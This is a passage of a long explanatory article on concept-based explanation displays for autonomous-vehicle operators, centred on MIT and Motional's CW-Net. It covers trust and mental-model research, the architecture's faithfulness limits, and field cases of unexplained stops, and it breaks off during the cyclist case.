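# Explanation displays for operators of autonomous vehicles: do displayed concepts help people predict and correct what the vehicle does?

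## What do operators need to know about an automated vehicle, and what can a display tell them?

An automated vehicle will sometimes brake hard on a road that looks empty. Engineers call this phantom braking if nothing is there, but the person supervising the car cannot know that at the time, because the sensors may have detected something the person missed. They often have only seconds to decide whether to wait, take over the controls, or let the car finish braking and report a fault afterwards. Developers build explanation displays to help with such decisions. These screens, sometimes accompanied by a voice, present some part of what the driving software has detected, what it is about to do, or why. One kind, the concept display, lists named categories such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and the strength the driving network assigns to each.

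The right decision depends on why the car stopped. Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, begins with this scene and asks whether the car has detected a hazard that the driver cannot see or the system has malfunctioned. Momchil Tomov works at Motional, a robotaxi developer that built a concept display called CW-Net with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). If there is a hazard, a driver who presses the accelerator may cause the crash that the car was avoiding. If there is no hazard, waiting can also cause harm. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* gives the example of a car that brakes for no apparent reason and blocks the path of an oncoming emergency vehicle.

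### Who the operators are

An operator is a person who supervises or assists an automated vehicle and can change what it does. The most familiar example is the driver of a partly automated car. Tesla's manual page for *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* says that the driver must stay attentive and ready to take over at all times. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the job as watching the road, understanding what the car is doing and taking control instantly if it hesitates or behaves unexpectedly. Drivers can see both the road and the car's screen. They can steer, brake or switch the automation off, but they cannot change how the software makes later decisions. They also have very little time to read a screen, because Tesla lets them engage the system at any speed below 140 km/h, and a car near that speed travels almost 39 metres each second.

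A safety driver sits behind the wheel of a test vehicle and takes over when it drives unsafely. Safety drivers have much the same view and time to react as any other driver, but their training is different, and they report after the drive to engineers who can change the software. Eoin Kenny, who led the work on CW-Net, told MIT News that the data behind its explanations could also go to an engineer. An explanation that comes too late to help with a takeover can therefore still be useful in a test vehicle, though it is much less useful in a customer's car.

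A remote assistant works in a control centre and sees the road only through the vehicle's cameras and data link. Assistants advise the vehicle or, at some companies, briefly drive it. If the vehicle has already stopped and asked for help, they may have longer to think than someone at the wheel. Nebot and Berrio Perez report that in Tesla's robotaxi pilot, which began in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, remote operators could watch the vehicles and potentially intervene.

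Passengers, unlike operators, can seldom do anything about a sudden stop. Reassurance may be all a passenger needs from a display, but an operator who feels reassured may be about to make a mistake. Research on explanations does not always distinguish between these audiences. *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) lists passengers, human drivers, remote operators, cyclists, traffic police and emergency responders among the possible recipients.

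### Where a stop can come from

*Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of CW-Net on a car whose driving software has three main parts. Perception turns camera and lidar readings into a description of nearby road users and obstacles (lidar measures distance with laser light). The planner uses that description to choose the vehicle's path, and the controller converts the path into steering, throttle and braking. Many designs add a prediction step before the planner to forecast where other road users will be over the next several seconds.

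An unexplained stop can have several causes, but the operator feels the same deceleration in each case. The perception system may report an object that does not exist. The planner may incorrectly assess a scene that the perception system got right. A separate emergency brake may also activate when no stop was planned.

Engineers once wrote most planners as rules they could inspect. Many newer planners are neural networks trained on recorded driving, and nobody can read the reason for a decision from their internal calculations. Some companies now use end-to-end systems, in which a single network is trained to turn sensor input into driving commands. Nebot and Berrio Perez report that Tesla did this with version 12 of its software, released in 2024. Such a system may not need an explicit list of objects to choose a path, so a list on the screen is weaker evidence of what the choice was based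 on.

### What an operator has to know

Human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, uses three concepts to describe what an operator needs. One is the mental model, a person's working idea of how the vehicle decides and what it will do next. *On Looking into the Black Box* (Rouse and Morris, 1985) defines mental models as what lets people describe a system's purpose and form, explain how it works and what state it is in, and predict its future states. In a chapter of *Mental Models*, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman observed that these models are incomplete and unstable, and that people have a very limited ability to "run" them in their heads. In his view, a model has to work but need not be technically accurate, and usually is not.

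An operator needs a mental model that correctly predicts what the car will do in situations where it is liable to go wrong, but does not need to understand a neural network. For example, an operator who believes "it stops for cyclists" will predict the car's behavior around cyclists correctly until it meets one that it does not stop for.

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of the current situation. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley defines it as having three levels: perceiving what is present, understanding what it means for the task, and anticipating what comes next. On the empty road, the driver perceives that the lane is clear and the car is braking, but doesn't understand why, and so has no basis for anticipating whether the car will stay put or set off again.

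Atakishiyev and colleagues match explanations to these levels. At the first level an explanation gives the action the car has chosen, at the second it gives the reason, and at the third it covers what the car would do if the scene changed. They suggest that the first two levels are perhaps more essential, because users care more about the scene the car is actually passing through. That may well be true of passengers, but it seems doubtful for operators, whose decision to take over depends on what the car is going to do. An operator who learns only the reason for the last action still has to predict the next one.

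How much explanation an operator needs also depends on what they have already seen. In *Explainability in Automated Driving*, Rakotonirainy, Zadeh and colleagues (2026) give the example of a car that slows for a pedestrian who is about to cross. An explanation is critical for safety if the driver has not noticed the pedestrian, but otherwise it is redundant and adds mental load. The researchers also distinguish two reasons why people want explanations. The car may contradict the driver's mental model, as in phantom braking, or the scene itself may be strange, as with a mattress on a motorway. Drivers who repeatedly encounter the same odd behaviour gradually learn to expect it and stop needing the explanation, so a display that was useful at first can become clutter.

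Trust calibration is the match between how far a person relies on a system and how reliable it is in the current situation. The usual starting point is John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, which treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Trusting a system beyond its capabilities leads to misuse. The review cites the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when its automated navigation malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Too little trust leads to disuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers.

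Lee and See describe two properties that trust needs besides the right overall level: resolution, which is how finely it distinguishes between levels of capability, and specificity, which is how much it varies with the particular function and moment. A driver whose trust is specific might relax in a motorway lane and keep a foot over the brake near roadworks. Manuals give some help with this. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations* lists construction zones, debris and unprotected turns across fast traffic, among other examples, and warns that rain, fog or direct sun can significantly degrade performance. A driver can learn from such a list which kinds of road call for caution, but not whether the car has misread the road ahead right now.

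Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) describe definitions of trust in automation whose first stage is a mental model accurate enough for the operator to understand and predict the system. Lee and See sort the information behind trust into performance (what the automation does), process (how it operates) and purpose (why it was built). Months of uneventful driving give an operator plenty of information about performance but almost none about process, which explanation displays try to provide.

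### What a display can show

Displays differ most in their content. The table gives an example of each main kind for the car on the empty road, assuming its planner has reacted to a stopped vehicle that does not exist.

| Content of the display | What the operator might see | What the operator still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Detected objects | A drawing of the lane and kerbs, with nothing ahead | What the planner reacted to |
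| Intended path | A line that ends a few metres in front of the car | Why the line ends there |
| Uncertainty | A confidence level, perhaps high, perhaps falling | What the software is unsure about, and whether high confidence is justified |
| Written or spoken reasons | "Stopping for a vehicle ahead" | Whether the sentence reflects the planner's decision or only sounds plausible |
| Concept activations | "Approaching stopped vehicle" at a high percentage | Whether the vehicle exists, and what the car will do next |

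When Tesla's system is driving a Model Y, the touchscreen displays the roadway and objects such as vehicles, pedestrians, kerbs and cyclists. An older edition of Tesla's manual page also describes a blue line that represents the intended driving path. A driver who sees a cyclist appear on this screen learns that the software has detected a cyclist, but not whether the planner took the cyclist into account. Some objects appear highlighted, which could mark them as relevant, but the driver would still not know what the car would have done without them.

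The drawing is also incomplete. Tesla's *Model Y Owner's Manual* for 2022 warned drivers that some vehicles might not appear on the touchscreen and that they should never rely on it to determine whether a vehicle is present. *All Tesla FSD Visualizations and What They Mean*, from the enthusiast site Not a Tesla App, said that the drawings in an earlier test version did not exactly match what the car could detect and use in its decisions, although Tesla kept the two close. This is an outside observer's description of old software, and Tesla may have since changed how closely they match.

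Tomov reports a clearer case of the same gap from Motional's tests. The test car detected a cyclist and stopped, but its experimental planner was not basing its decisions on the cyclist. A backup safety system had braked. If a screen had shown only detected objects, a driver could reasonably have concluded that the planner had stopped for the cyclist.

Uncertainty displays can prompt an operator to watch more closely before anything goes wrong, but they would not flag mistakes that the network makes with high confidence, such as detecting a vehicle that isn't there.

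Written and spoken reasons are easy to follow, but they may come from a different program than the one driving the car. Atakishiyev and colleagues gave five recorded traffic scenes to LLaVA, a general-purpose model that answers questions about images, and asked it to explain the car's behaviour. It appeared to give correct reasons in reply to ordinary questions but failed on questions designed to trip it up. LLaVA had not chosen any of the actions, so even its correct answers were descriptions of the scene rather than reports of how the car chose its actions. CW-Net's developers tried to avoid this problem by making the last stage of the planner use the displayed concepts to choose a path.

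### Four outcomes that studies often merge

A display can affect an operator in four ways. The operator may feel better informed, which a questionnaire can measure. The operator may understand a past action, which a researcher can check by asking why the car stopped and comparing the answer with the software's records. The operator may also predict the car's next action more accurately, or intervene correctly. Each of these can occur without the others, though people often treat them as successive steps.

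If a display gave a fluent but false reason for the stop on the empty road, the driver would feel informed without understanding why the vehicle stopped. A true reason, such as "the planner reacted to a vehicle that was not there", explains that stop, but the driver can't use it to predict where the next one will happen without also learning what triggers the error. Even a driver who correctly predicts a phantom stop may not have time to prevent it, or may react by swerving.

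Attitudes are a particularly poor measure of performance. Lee and See discuss a 1993 experiment that used a scale of complacency, meaning a general tendency to trust automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on the scale detected 53.4% of its failures, while the others detected 18.7%. Someone using the questionnaire to choose supervisors for the machine would probably have picked the group that missed more failures.

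MIT News reports that CW-Net's explanations significantly improved people's predictions of what a vehicle would do, and adds that a safety driver with this knowledge could slow down or switch to manual driving sooner. The improvement in prediction is a measured result, while earlier intervention is a reasonable inference from it. Testing that inference would require measuring what drivers do with the controls, including how often they rightly leave the car alone because it has stopped for something real.

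## How does a display get concepts out of a driving network?

A driving network converts each scene into long lists of numbers, none of which has to stand for a cyclist or a stopped vehicle. To display "approaching stopped vehicle" at 80%, engineers have to train additional software, called a concept classifier, to turn those numbers into named concepts. They can then make the car drive by those concepts, or let the original network drive and show the concepts alongside. The screen can look the same either way, but the operator has different grounds for believing it.

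### From bird photographs to driving

*Concept Bottleneck Models*, published by Pang Wei Koh and colleagues in 2020, strongly influenced the design of networks that make decisions through named concepts. A network of this type first estimates a set of concepts that people have defined, then computes its answer from those estimates alone. In one standard test, the network estimates 112 labelled attributes, such as "has yellow belly", from photographs of birds and uses the estimates to identify which of 200 species each photograph shows. The concept layer is called a bottleneck because information in the photograph can affect the answer only through that layer. Someone inspecting a wrong answer can look for the attribute that caused it, or change an attribute by hand and see whether the answer changes.

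A company with a working planner would rather not train a new one from scratch to get this benefit. Wrapper methods replace only the last stage of an already trained network. In 2023 Eoin Kenny, Mycal Tucker and Julie Shah published one, the prototype-wrapper network, which explains an action by how similar the current situation is to examples that people have picked. An operator would learn that the scene resembles an earlier left turn, but would still have to work out in what respect. CW-Net (Concept-Wrapper Network), also from Kenny and Shah, keeps the wrapper but uses named concepts instead of examples.

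Jessica Echterhoff and colleagues applied a concept bottleneck to driving in *Driving Through the Concept Gridlock* (2024), which puts human-defined concepts inside a model that processes driving as a sequence. They proposed using the model to predict when a driver will intervene, for instance while adaptive cruise control or lane keeping is active. According to Tomov, most explainable AI research has been done in computer simulations, whereas CW-Net ran on a real vehicle.

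### How the original planner chooses a path

Motional's experimental planner is a modified version of DriveIRL, which Tung Phan-Minh and colleagues published in 2023. IRL stands for inverse reinforcement learning, a way of learning a scoring rule from recordings of human driving. The planner generates a set of candidate paths, scores each one and picks the best.

First, a scene encoder H condenses the positions and movements of nearby road users into a list of numbers. A path generator G then proposes 143 smooth paths towards points along the route. The scene encoder, which the developers had previously trained to forecast how road users move, contributes three more, and this brings the total to 146. A second encoder, E, combines each path with the scene. Its output for path i is another list of numbers, zᵢ, which represents the car's situation if it takes that path. Finally, a scoring layer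 R converts each zᵢ into a single score, and the planner selects the path with the highest:

chosen path = argmaxᵢ R(zᵢ)

("Argmax" means the value of i with the largest score.) An engineer can read all 146 scores but can't tell from them why one is 4.1 and another is 3.7. The difference comes from z, which has no labels.

### Where CW-Net fits in

The developers of CW-Net froze the two encoders and the path generator, so that training could not change them. They removed the scoring layer R and put two small networks in its place. The first is the concept classifier, C, which converts each zᵢ into a handful of concept activations. The second is a new scoring layer, R′, which receives those activations and nothing else:

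chosen path = argmaxᵢ R′(C(zᵢ))

The method freezes parts of the original model, but the part that makes the final choice is new. MIT News's description of the original model as unaltered is therefore true only of the frozen parts.

C runs once for every candidate path, so a concept can have 146 different activations at once. "Left" should be high for paths that turn left and low for the others. "Approaching stopped vehicle" may be high for a path that continues down the lane and lower for one that brakes early.

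Training has two aims, and each has its own loss, a number that measures error and that training tries to reduce. The first loss compares the activations with labels that people attached to the training scenes. It uses cross-entropy, which penalises a network by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer. The penalty is about 0.1 if the network gave the right answer 90%, and 2.3 if it gave it only 10%. Averaged over k paths, the concept loss is:

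L_concept = (1/2k) Σᵢ (mean loss over groups of exclusive concepts + mean loss over yes-or-no concepts)

The second loss applies cross-entropy to the choice of path. Here the right answer is whichever path the original planner chose, even if a human driver would have done something else. The total is the average of the two:

L_total = ½ (L_concept + L_trajectory)

The developers also adjusted the calculation to give rare cases more influence, using a technique called focal loss.

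The second loss trains CW-Net to copy the planner's mistakes as well as its good decisions. This suits an explanation display, because a wrapper that drove better than the original planner would no longer show an operator how that planner goes wrong. As a side effect, the second loss can also shape the activations, along with the training to match the labels, because C and R′ learn together.

Kenny and colleagues' 2024 preprint describes two training sets, one of 500,000 scenes and one of 3 million. Each scene came with 141 additional paths, which makes 70.5 million or 423 million training examples. MIT News reports 130 million scenes, which matches neither set, so the developers may have changed the data before the paper appeared in *Nature*.

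### The vocabulary

Each training set had its own concepts.

| Type of concept | Eight-concept version | Ten-concept version |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Left; right; straight | None |
| Speed | Stopped; slow (in effect, any movement) | Stopped; slow (1–2 metres per second); fast (above 2 metres per second) |
| Other road users | Approaching stopped vehicle; close (within 3 metres of another vehicle) | Following a vehicle; close to a pedestrian; close to a cyclist |
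| Place | Intersection | Intersection; stop sign; traffic light; passenger pick-up and drop-off zone |

These labels have narrower or stranger meanings than the English words suggest. "Fast" begins at 7.2 km/h, the pace of a slow jog. "Close" refers only to vehicles, so a car passing within a metre of a pedestrian might not activate it. An operator would have to learn the definitions before the test drive, because the screen has room only for the labels.

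The percentages also work differently in the two versions. In the eight-concept version, the activations for left, right and straight add up to 100%, as do those for stopped and slow. The other three concepts are separate yes-or-no estimates. In the ten-concept version, every concept is a separate estimate, so "slow" and "fast" can both be at 70%.

Neither list has a concept for roadworks, an animal or a traffic cone. If the planner reacts to roadworks, the reaction has to reach R′ through existing concepts, and the operator will see it under one of their names. The developers chose Motional's prototype partly because its data already had suitable annotations, so earlier labelling work limited what the screen could show more than any study of operators' needs did.

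### Does the wrapped car still drive like the original?

Kenny and colleagues compared the two planners on nuPlan, a large public benchmark that measures how closely an automated driver matches a human expert. When following a lane or slowing from high speed, the original planner covered more than 93% of the distance the human driver covered and avoided collisions in more than 90% of cases. After five seconds it was less than a metre from where the human had been. It did worse when setting off from a standstill, covering 74% of the human's distance, avoiding collisions in 81% of cases and ending up 1.2 metres away.

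The wrapped version's results differed from these by less than 0.01 on average across the measures. Tomov puts the difference in driving capability at less than 1%. This test therefore doesn't support the fear that explanations must reduce performance, although the planner was experimental and already had many collisions before it was wrapped.

The two planners can still choose differently in rare scenes that barely affect an average, and those are the scenes where an operator most needs a correct explanation. Even where R and R′ choose the same path, they may do so for different reasons. When the wrapper is driving, this hardly matters to the operator, because R′ controls the car. It would matter to an engineer studying the wrapped car to understand the original planner.

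The close match is also a little puzzling. If the eight concepts were plain yes-or-no labels, they could describe at most 48 situations: three kinds of steering, two of speed, and two values for each of the other three concepts. The planner has 146 paths to tell apart, so many would tie. R′ must get the rest of its information from the exact values, such as the difference between 0.81 and 0.84. These values can contain information about a path that the concept's name doesn't describe, which is called leakage.

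### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a car has only two candidate paths, carry on or brake, and three concepts. Every number in this example is invented. The scoring layer multiplies each activation c by a weight w and adds up the results:

R′ = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₃c₃

The table compares two imaginary planners, A and B, that have the same activations but different weights. A concept's push towards braking is its weight times the difference between its activation for braking and its activation for carrying on.

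| Concept | Activation, carry on | Activation, brake | Weight in A | Push towards braking in A | Weight in B | Push towards braking in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching stopped vehicle | 0.90 | 0.40 | −2.0 | +1.00 | −0.2 | +0.10 |
| Intersection | 0.95 | 0.95 | −1.0 | 0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Slow | 0.10 | 0.80 | −0.5 | −0.35 | +2.0 | +1.40 |
| Total | | | | +0.65 | | +1.50 |

Planner A scores carrying on at −2.80 and braking at −2.15. Planner B scores them at −0.93 and +0.57, so both cars brake. If the screen shows the activations for the chosen path, both operators see the same three readings: "intersection" 95%, "slow" 80% and "approaching stopped vehicle" 40%.

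Planner A braked because of the stopped vehicle, which had the lowest reading on the screen. "Slow", at 80%, counted against braking. In planner B, "slow" accounted for nearly all of the decision to brake. The screen shows that a concept is active, but its weight is hidden inside R′. Without the weight, the operator cannot tell how much the concept counted, or whether it counted for or against braking.

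Suppose the reading for the stopped vehicle now falls to zero for both paths. Planner A's scores become −1.00 for carrying on and −1.35 for braking, so its car moves off. Planner B's scores become −0.75 for carrying on and +0.65 for braking, so its car keeps braking. An operator who had concluded that each car was waiting for a stopped vehicle would expect both to move off, and would be wrong about Planner B's.

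"Intersection" has the highest reading but no effect on the choice of path, because it subtracts 0.95 from both scores and leaves the gap between them unchanged. In a weighted sum, this happens to any concept that is equally active for every path. Four of the ten concepts in the second list describe a place: an intersection, a stop sign, a traffic light or a pick-up zone. Over a few seconds of travel, their activations may differ little between paths. A display at a busy junction could therefore show mainly these concepts and still not explain why the car took one path over another.

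The real R′ is a small neural network and can do more than add. For example, it could penalise speed more heavily at an intersection than on an open road. A concept with the same activation for every path could then affect the choice by changing how much another concept counts. Operators would find this even harder to work out from a row of percentages. The display could help by showing each concept's contribution to the choice, or its activation for both the chosen and rejected paths. In the example, seeing "approaching stopped vehicle" at 90% if the car carries on and 40% if it brakes would give operators a much better clue than seeing the 40% alone.

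### Reading the concepts while the original planner drives

Kenny and colleagues also built a parallel version. Here the original scoring layer R stays in place and drives the car as before. A concept classifier receives the same numbers zᵢ and sends its output to the screen, and nothing it produces returns to the planner:

chosen path = argmaxᵢ R(zᵢ)

displayed concepts = C(zᵢ)

Engineers can add this version, remove it, or retrain it with other concepts without changing how the car drives, so they have no new planner to validate. In the serial version, changing the set of concepts means training another driving network.

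But R may not use the information that C outputs, just as a planner may not use an object drawn on the screen. If the display shows "close to cyclist" at 90%, something in zᵢ correlates with cyclists, yet R may give it no weight and slow the car because of a bend.

The developers acknowledge that the parallel version may be less faithful, but say there is ample evidence that after-the-fact explanations like this are often faithful. They cite two well-known methods that estimate which inputs mattered to a network's output. Julie Shah, a senior author of the CW-Net paper, has since co-written a less favourable assessment of such methods. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) says they generally remain correlational, because they can show which features accompany an output without establishing what caused it. Evidence that the explanations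 are often faithful is also of limited use to operators, because they cannot tell from the screen whether the current one is an exception.

### What causal faithfulness guarantees

An explanation is causally faithful if the reasons it states are among the causes of the decision. Kenny told MIT News that this property gives CW-Net's explanations certain guarantees. In the serial version, one guarantee follows from the formula. R′ receives only the concept activations, so the planner's choice can differ between two scenes only if at least one path's activations differ. The parallel version lacks this guarantee because R receives the full zᵢ and can respond to differences that don't change the concept activations.

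This guarantee is limited, because the activation that changed may belong to a path the car rejected, or may have changed too little to alter the percentage on the screen. Tomov goes further and writes that if the car brakes, a particular concept triggered the braking and the car can report which one. The formula does not support this, because under it the whole set of activations causes the choice. With planner A in the example, a prominent reading can have no effect, or can count against the path the car took.

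The guarantee also covers only the choice among the 146 candidates, not why the generator offered those paths. Readings for "approaching stopped vehicle" were higher on one large test track than in a car park, and Kenny and colleagues traced the difference to problems with the path generator. The guarantee doesn't cover braking that starts outside the planner either. When Motional's test car stopped for a cyclist, the stop came from its backup system, not from any concept in the planner.

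A faithful explanation can also include a concept that is false of the scene. If C activates "approaching stopped vehicle" on an empty road and R′ brakes as a result, the explanation is faithful because that concept did cause the braking. An operator dealing with phantom braking often needs to know that cause.

### How much do the displayed concepts count?

Rountree and colleagues tried to measure the influence that the example does not show. For pairs of matched test inputs, they replaced one input's concept values with the other's, one group of concepts at a time, and recorded how much the network's output changed. They then calculated the share of the total change that came from active concepts, meaning those labeled as present. The rest came from concepts labeled as absent.

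They ran the test on CW-Net's architecture in two simulations. In CarRacing, a simple driving game, the concepts were left, right and straight, and exactly one applied at any time. CW-Net identified the correct concept 90% of the time, yet the active concept accounted for only 33.1% of the effect, as expected if the effect were spread evenly over all three. In a simulation of one aircraft following another, two of four concepts were always active. Together they accounted for 50.0% of the effect, again an even spread, although CW-Net's accuracy was 91.2% on one pair of concepts and 98.2% on the other.

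When "straight" was the correct label in the driving game, variations in "left" accounted for 37.4% of the effect on the output, and variations in "straight" for 33.2%. An operator who saw a high reading for "straight" would have had no sign of this. The problem also occurs in models without wrappers. On the bird photographs, the active attributes in a concept bottleneck model of Koh's design accounted for 41.6% of the effect. The researchers used a different procedure there, setting one attribute at a time to absent, so that figure is not strictly comparable with the other two.

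These results are consistent with the guarantee described above. Every influence on the output passed through the concepts, but not mainly through the ones a person would read as the reasons.

One could object to the standard because the absence of something can be a good reason for an action. A car may carry on because "close to pedestrian" is near zero, and an operator would be right to count this as part of the explanation. The objection is weaker in CarRacing, where "not left" and "not right" add nothing to "straight". A stronger reservation is that Rountree and colleagues did not test the Motional car, which chooses among fixed paths and has more concepts, several of which can be active together. Their figures make it unsafe to assume that the Motional car's most active concepts are the most influential, but they don't show how much the two differ in that car.

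### Concept-based models since CW-Net

Rountree and colleagues propose a successor, the Causal Concept Wrapper Network (CCW-Net), which can represent each concept by several numbers instead of one. These numbers form an arrow, or vector, whose length shows how strongly the concept is present and whose direction shows what form it takes in the scene. If a concept is absent, its vector shrinks to zero and adds nothing to the output. Additional losses penalise the network if inactive concepts affect the result, if the active concepts do not add up to the expert's action, or if the concepts' effects depend on one another.

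With these changes, active concepts accounted for 94.5% of the effect in the aircraft simulation and 89.8% in CarRacing. Most of the gain came from the new architecture, since the shares were already 88.1% and 87.5% without the additional losses. Accuracy barely fell in the aircraft simulation. In CarRacing, CCW-Net's error in reproducing the expert's actions was about 28 times CW-Net's (0.0419 against 0.0015), although both could complete the task.

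The method also depends on careful labelling. In a separate set of runs on the aircraft task, the researchers made 10% of the labels wrong, and the share carried by active concepts fell from 97.3% to 71.6%. Concept accuracy barely changed, from 96.4% to 96.2%, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the drop.

The longer description of each concept brings back part of the old problem for operators. The aircraft version used a vector of 16 numbers per concept. A display could show the length of this vector as a percentage, but the vector's direction also influences the action and has no name to display.

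*A Concept-Based Explainable AI Approach to Action Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (Iorio, 2025) uses concepts to recognise driving actions. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) has no fixed vocabulary of concepts. It trains a network to learn features that differ from one another, so that people can interpret them more easily. Its tests included the official leaderboard of CARLA, a driving simulator. With this method, developers do not have to label concepts, but someone still has to decide what each feature represents before an operator could use it.

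According to The Rundown AI's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, the developers' project page described CW-Net in September 2026 as a proof of concept, tested in limited scenarios with one type of planner. The wrapper was easy to insert because that planner already kept a separate list of numbers for each candidate path. An end-to-end system that outputs steering and braking directly may have no such list. CW-Net could wrap one such system, the CarRacing network, but with only three concepts and on a simulated track.

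## What happened when a safety driver used a concept display in a real car?

Kenny and colleagues tested CW-Net on a Motional robotaxi and described the results in the first version of their preprint, in November 2024. They report three cases in which the car stopped and the displayed concepts suggested a reason other than the obvious one. The cases show how people used the concept readings and what else they had to do to find out why the car had stopped. They are more like debugging reports than an experiment, because the team did not compare matched sets of drives with and without the display.

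### The car, the crew and the screen

The tests took place on a closed course or in a private lot, with a safety driver behind the wheel and a support engineer and a researcher riding along. The screen showed the objects the car had detected, the path it intended to follow, and the concepts with their percentages, so people in the car could compare them. For example, they could see if the car had detected a cyclist while the reading for "close to cyclist" stayed near zero. The engineer and researcher could study the screen while the driver watched the road, but a driver in a customer's car would not have that help.

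The published accounts differ on where the tests took place. Tomov writes that the team collected data on a private track and on public roads around Las Vegas, but according to the preprint, every test was on private ground. The Rundown AI offers a likely explanation, which is that the public-road recordings were made for an online study while a person drove the car manually. If so, nobody has yet reported a safety driver using the concept display in traffic with the planner in control.

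Kenny and colleagues chose the planner partly because it would surprise people. Tomov describes it as an earlier experimental version that performed competitively but had notable gaps. This made sense for a demonstration, because a display can correct little when the car always does what the driver expects. But the three cases therefore can't show how often a display would help in a more mature car, where the driver might look at thousands of unremarkable readings for every useful one. The team also interviewed four safety drivers and an engineer but did not report the interviews, which might have shown whether other drivers formed the same mistaken beliefs.

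### The planner does not have the last word

To run the planner on a real car, the team used Lab2Car (Heim, Suárez-Ruiz and colleagues, 2024), a safety layer between a planner and the car's controls. Lab2Car treats the planner's path as a rough sketch and fits a smooth curve to it. It then uses the map and the predicted movements of other road users to calculate how far forward and how far to each side the car may safely be at each moment. An optimiser then searches for a comfortable path that stays within those limits and close to the sketch. If the sketch runs into a stopped car, the final path should end behind it.

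A car can therefore stop safely even when its planner's path would have kept it moving. Heim and colleagues saw this on a private track with a different planner, Urban Driver. They first set Lab2Car to ignore other road users, and the safety driver had to take over twice because the planner failed to stop for a vehicle ahead. When the researchers replayed the scenes in simulation, the planner's path led to a collision. They then repeated the tests with the full safety limits, and the car stopped behind the other vehicle. The planner had not improved, but someone in the driver's seat could easily have thought it had.

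The Lab2Car simulations show how much a safety layer can hide a planner's faults. Across 1,602 recorded driving scenes of 30 seconds each, Urban Driver had about 6 front collisions per 100 scenes when Lab2Car accounted only for fixed obstacles. When Lab2Car also set limits for moving road users, Urban Driver had fewer than 1 per 100, but the average distance travelled fell from 214 metres to 136.

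The safety layer might even start a stop that the planner then prolongs. On the track, Urban Driver sometimes got stuck after stopping and kept proposing that the car stay where it was, for reasons unrelated to Lab2Car. To find faults that the safety layer has hidden, Heim and colleagues recommend comparing the planner's sketch with the final path and replaying the scene in simulation. Both methods also help check the concept display, because CW-Net's concepts can explain only what the planner chose.

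### The parked cars near a pickup zone

In the first case, the car stopped near a passenger pickup zone. The display indicated nearby parked cars as the reason, although the zone was the obvious explanation because cars are supposed to stop there.

Pickup zones tend to have parked cars in them, so a driver would usually expect stops in the same places under either explanation. The predictions would differ for an empty zone or for a row of parked cars elsewhere. A driver who wrongly thought the zone caused the stops could be surprised when the car stopped beside parked cars on an ordinary street.

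This case used the parallel version of CW-Net, in which the displayed concepts do not affect the driving. The planner could therefore have stopped for something else nearby, such as the pickup zone, even if something in its internal numbers was associated with parked cars.

Someone could test the display's explanation by moving only the parked cars and driving the route again. If the car then drove through, the parked cars would have mattered to the stop. Setting the concept reading to zero would not test the explanation, because the car would still choose the same path. The evidence has to come from changing the scene or examining the original scoring layer.

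The reading could still be useful to a driver. If stops reliably coincide with parked cars, a driver can predict them without knowing exactly what the planner is computing. But the association may hold in one parking lot and fail in the next, and the display would give no warning of the change.

### The traffic cone

In the next case, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the driver assumed that the cone was the cause. But the screen showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was none. The team removed the cone, and the car still stopped. Tomov concludes that the planner was "hallucinating" a stopped vehicle.

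CW-Net has no concept for a traffic cone, so the display could not have confirmed the driver's first belief even if it had been correct. If the planner had mistaken the cone for a vehicle, the screen could have shown the same reading. Removing the cone was therefore an important check, because it separated two explanations that the driver could not have distinguished from the display alone.

It left others open. The table lists five possible causes and the results to expect from two checks under each. The team carried out the first check. In the second, which is hypothetical, engineers would replay the recorded scene through the planner with the activation for "approaching stopped vehicle" set to zero for every path. For simplicity, the table assumes only one cause is at work.

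| Possible cause of the stop | Cone removed from the road | Stopped-vehicle concept set to zero in a replay |
|---|---|---|
| Planner mistakes the cone for a stopped vehicle | Car drives on | Planner chooses to drive on |
| Planner reacts to the cone through another concept | Car drives on | Planner still chooses to stop |
| Planner registers a stopped vehicle without any help from the cone | Car stops | Planner chooses to drive on |
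| Planner reacts to something else at that spot through another concept | Car stops | Planner still chooses to stop |
| A safety system stops the car although the planner wants to drive on | Car stops | Planner chooses to drive on, as it had before the change |

The car stopped without the cone, which rules out the first two explanations. The reading on the screen supports the third, but a high reading can accompany a decision without influencing it much. The replay would help distinguish the third explanation from the fourth. To distinguish the third from the last, engineers would also need to check what the planner had chosen before they changed anything.

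Repeating the run without the cone would make the check much stronger. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that the car stopped at this spot for unrelated reasons on one run in five. Even if the cone had caused the earlier stops, there would be a 20% chance of a stop on the first run after the team removed it. The chance of three such stops in a row would be 0.8%, assuming the runs were independent. Alternating between runs with and without the cone would also make the check much stronger.

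The check also does not show that the cone could never stop the car. The cone and another cause may each have been enough to stop it, in which case removing only one would have made no difference. The team could test this by placing the cone on a stretch of track where the car normally kept going.

Tomov traces the phantom vehicle to the planner's past training data. That may be right, but removing a cone can't show it. The team would have to find the training scenes responsible, for instance by retraining the planner without them and repeating the drive. Kenny and colleagues also linked higher readings for this concept to problems with the path generator, which is a reason to look beyond the training data. Tomov adds that the explanation helped the researchers eventually resolve the fault. An incomplete diagnosis can still help in this way, because it gives engineers a better place to start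 than the cone did.

### The cyclist

In the last case the car stopped for a cyclist, and the driver believed the planner had taken the cyclist into account. This was reasonable, because the perception system had detected the cyclist and, according to MIT News, the car stopped consistently on approach. But the reading for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%.

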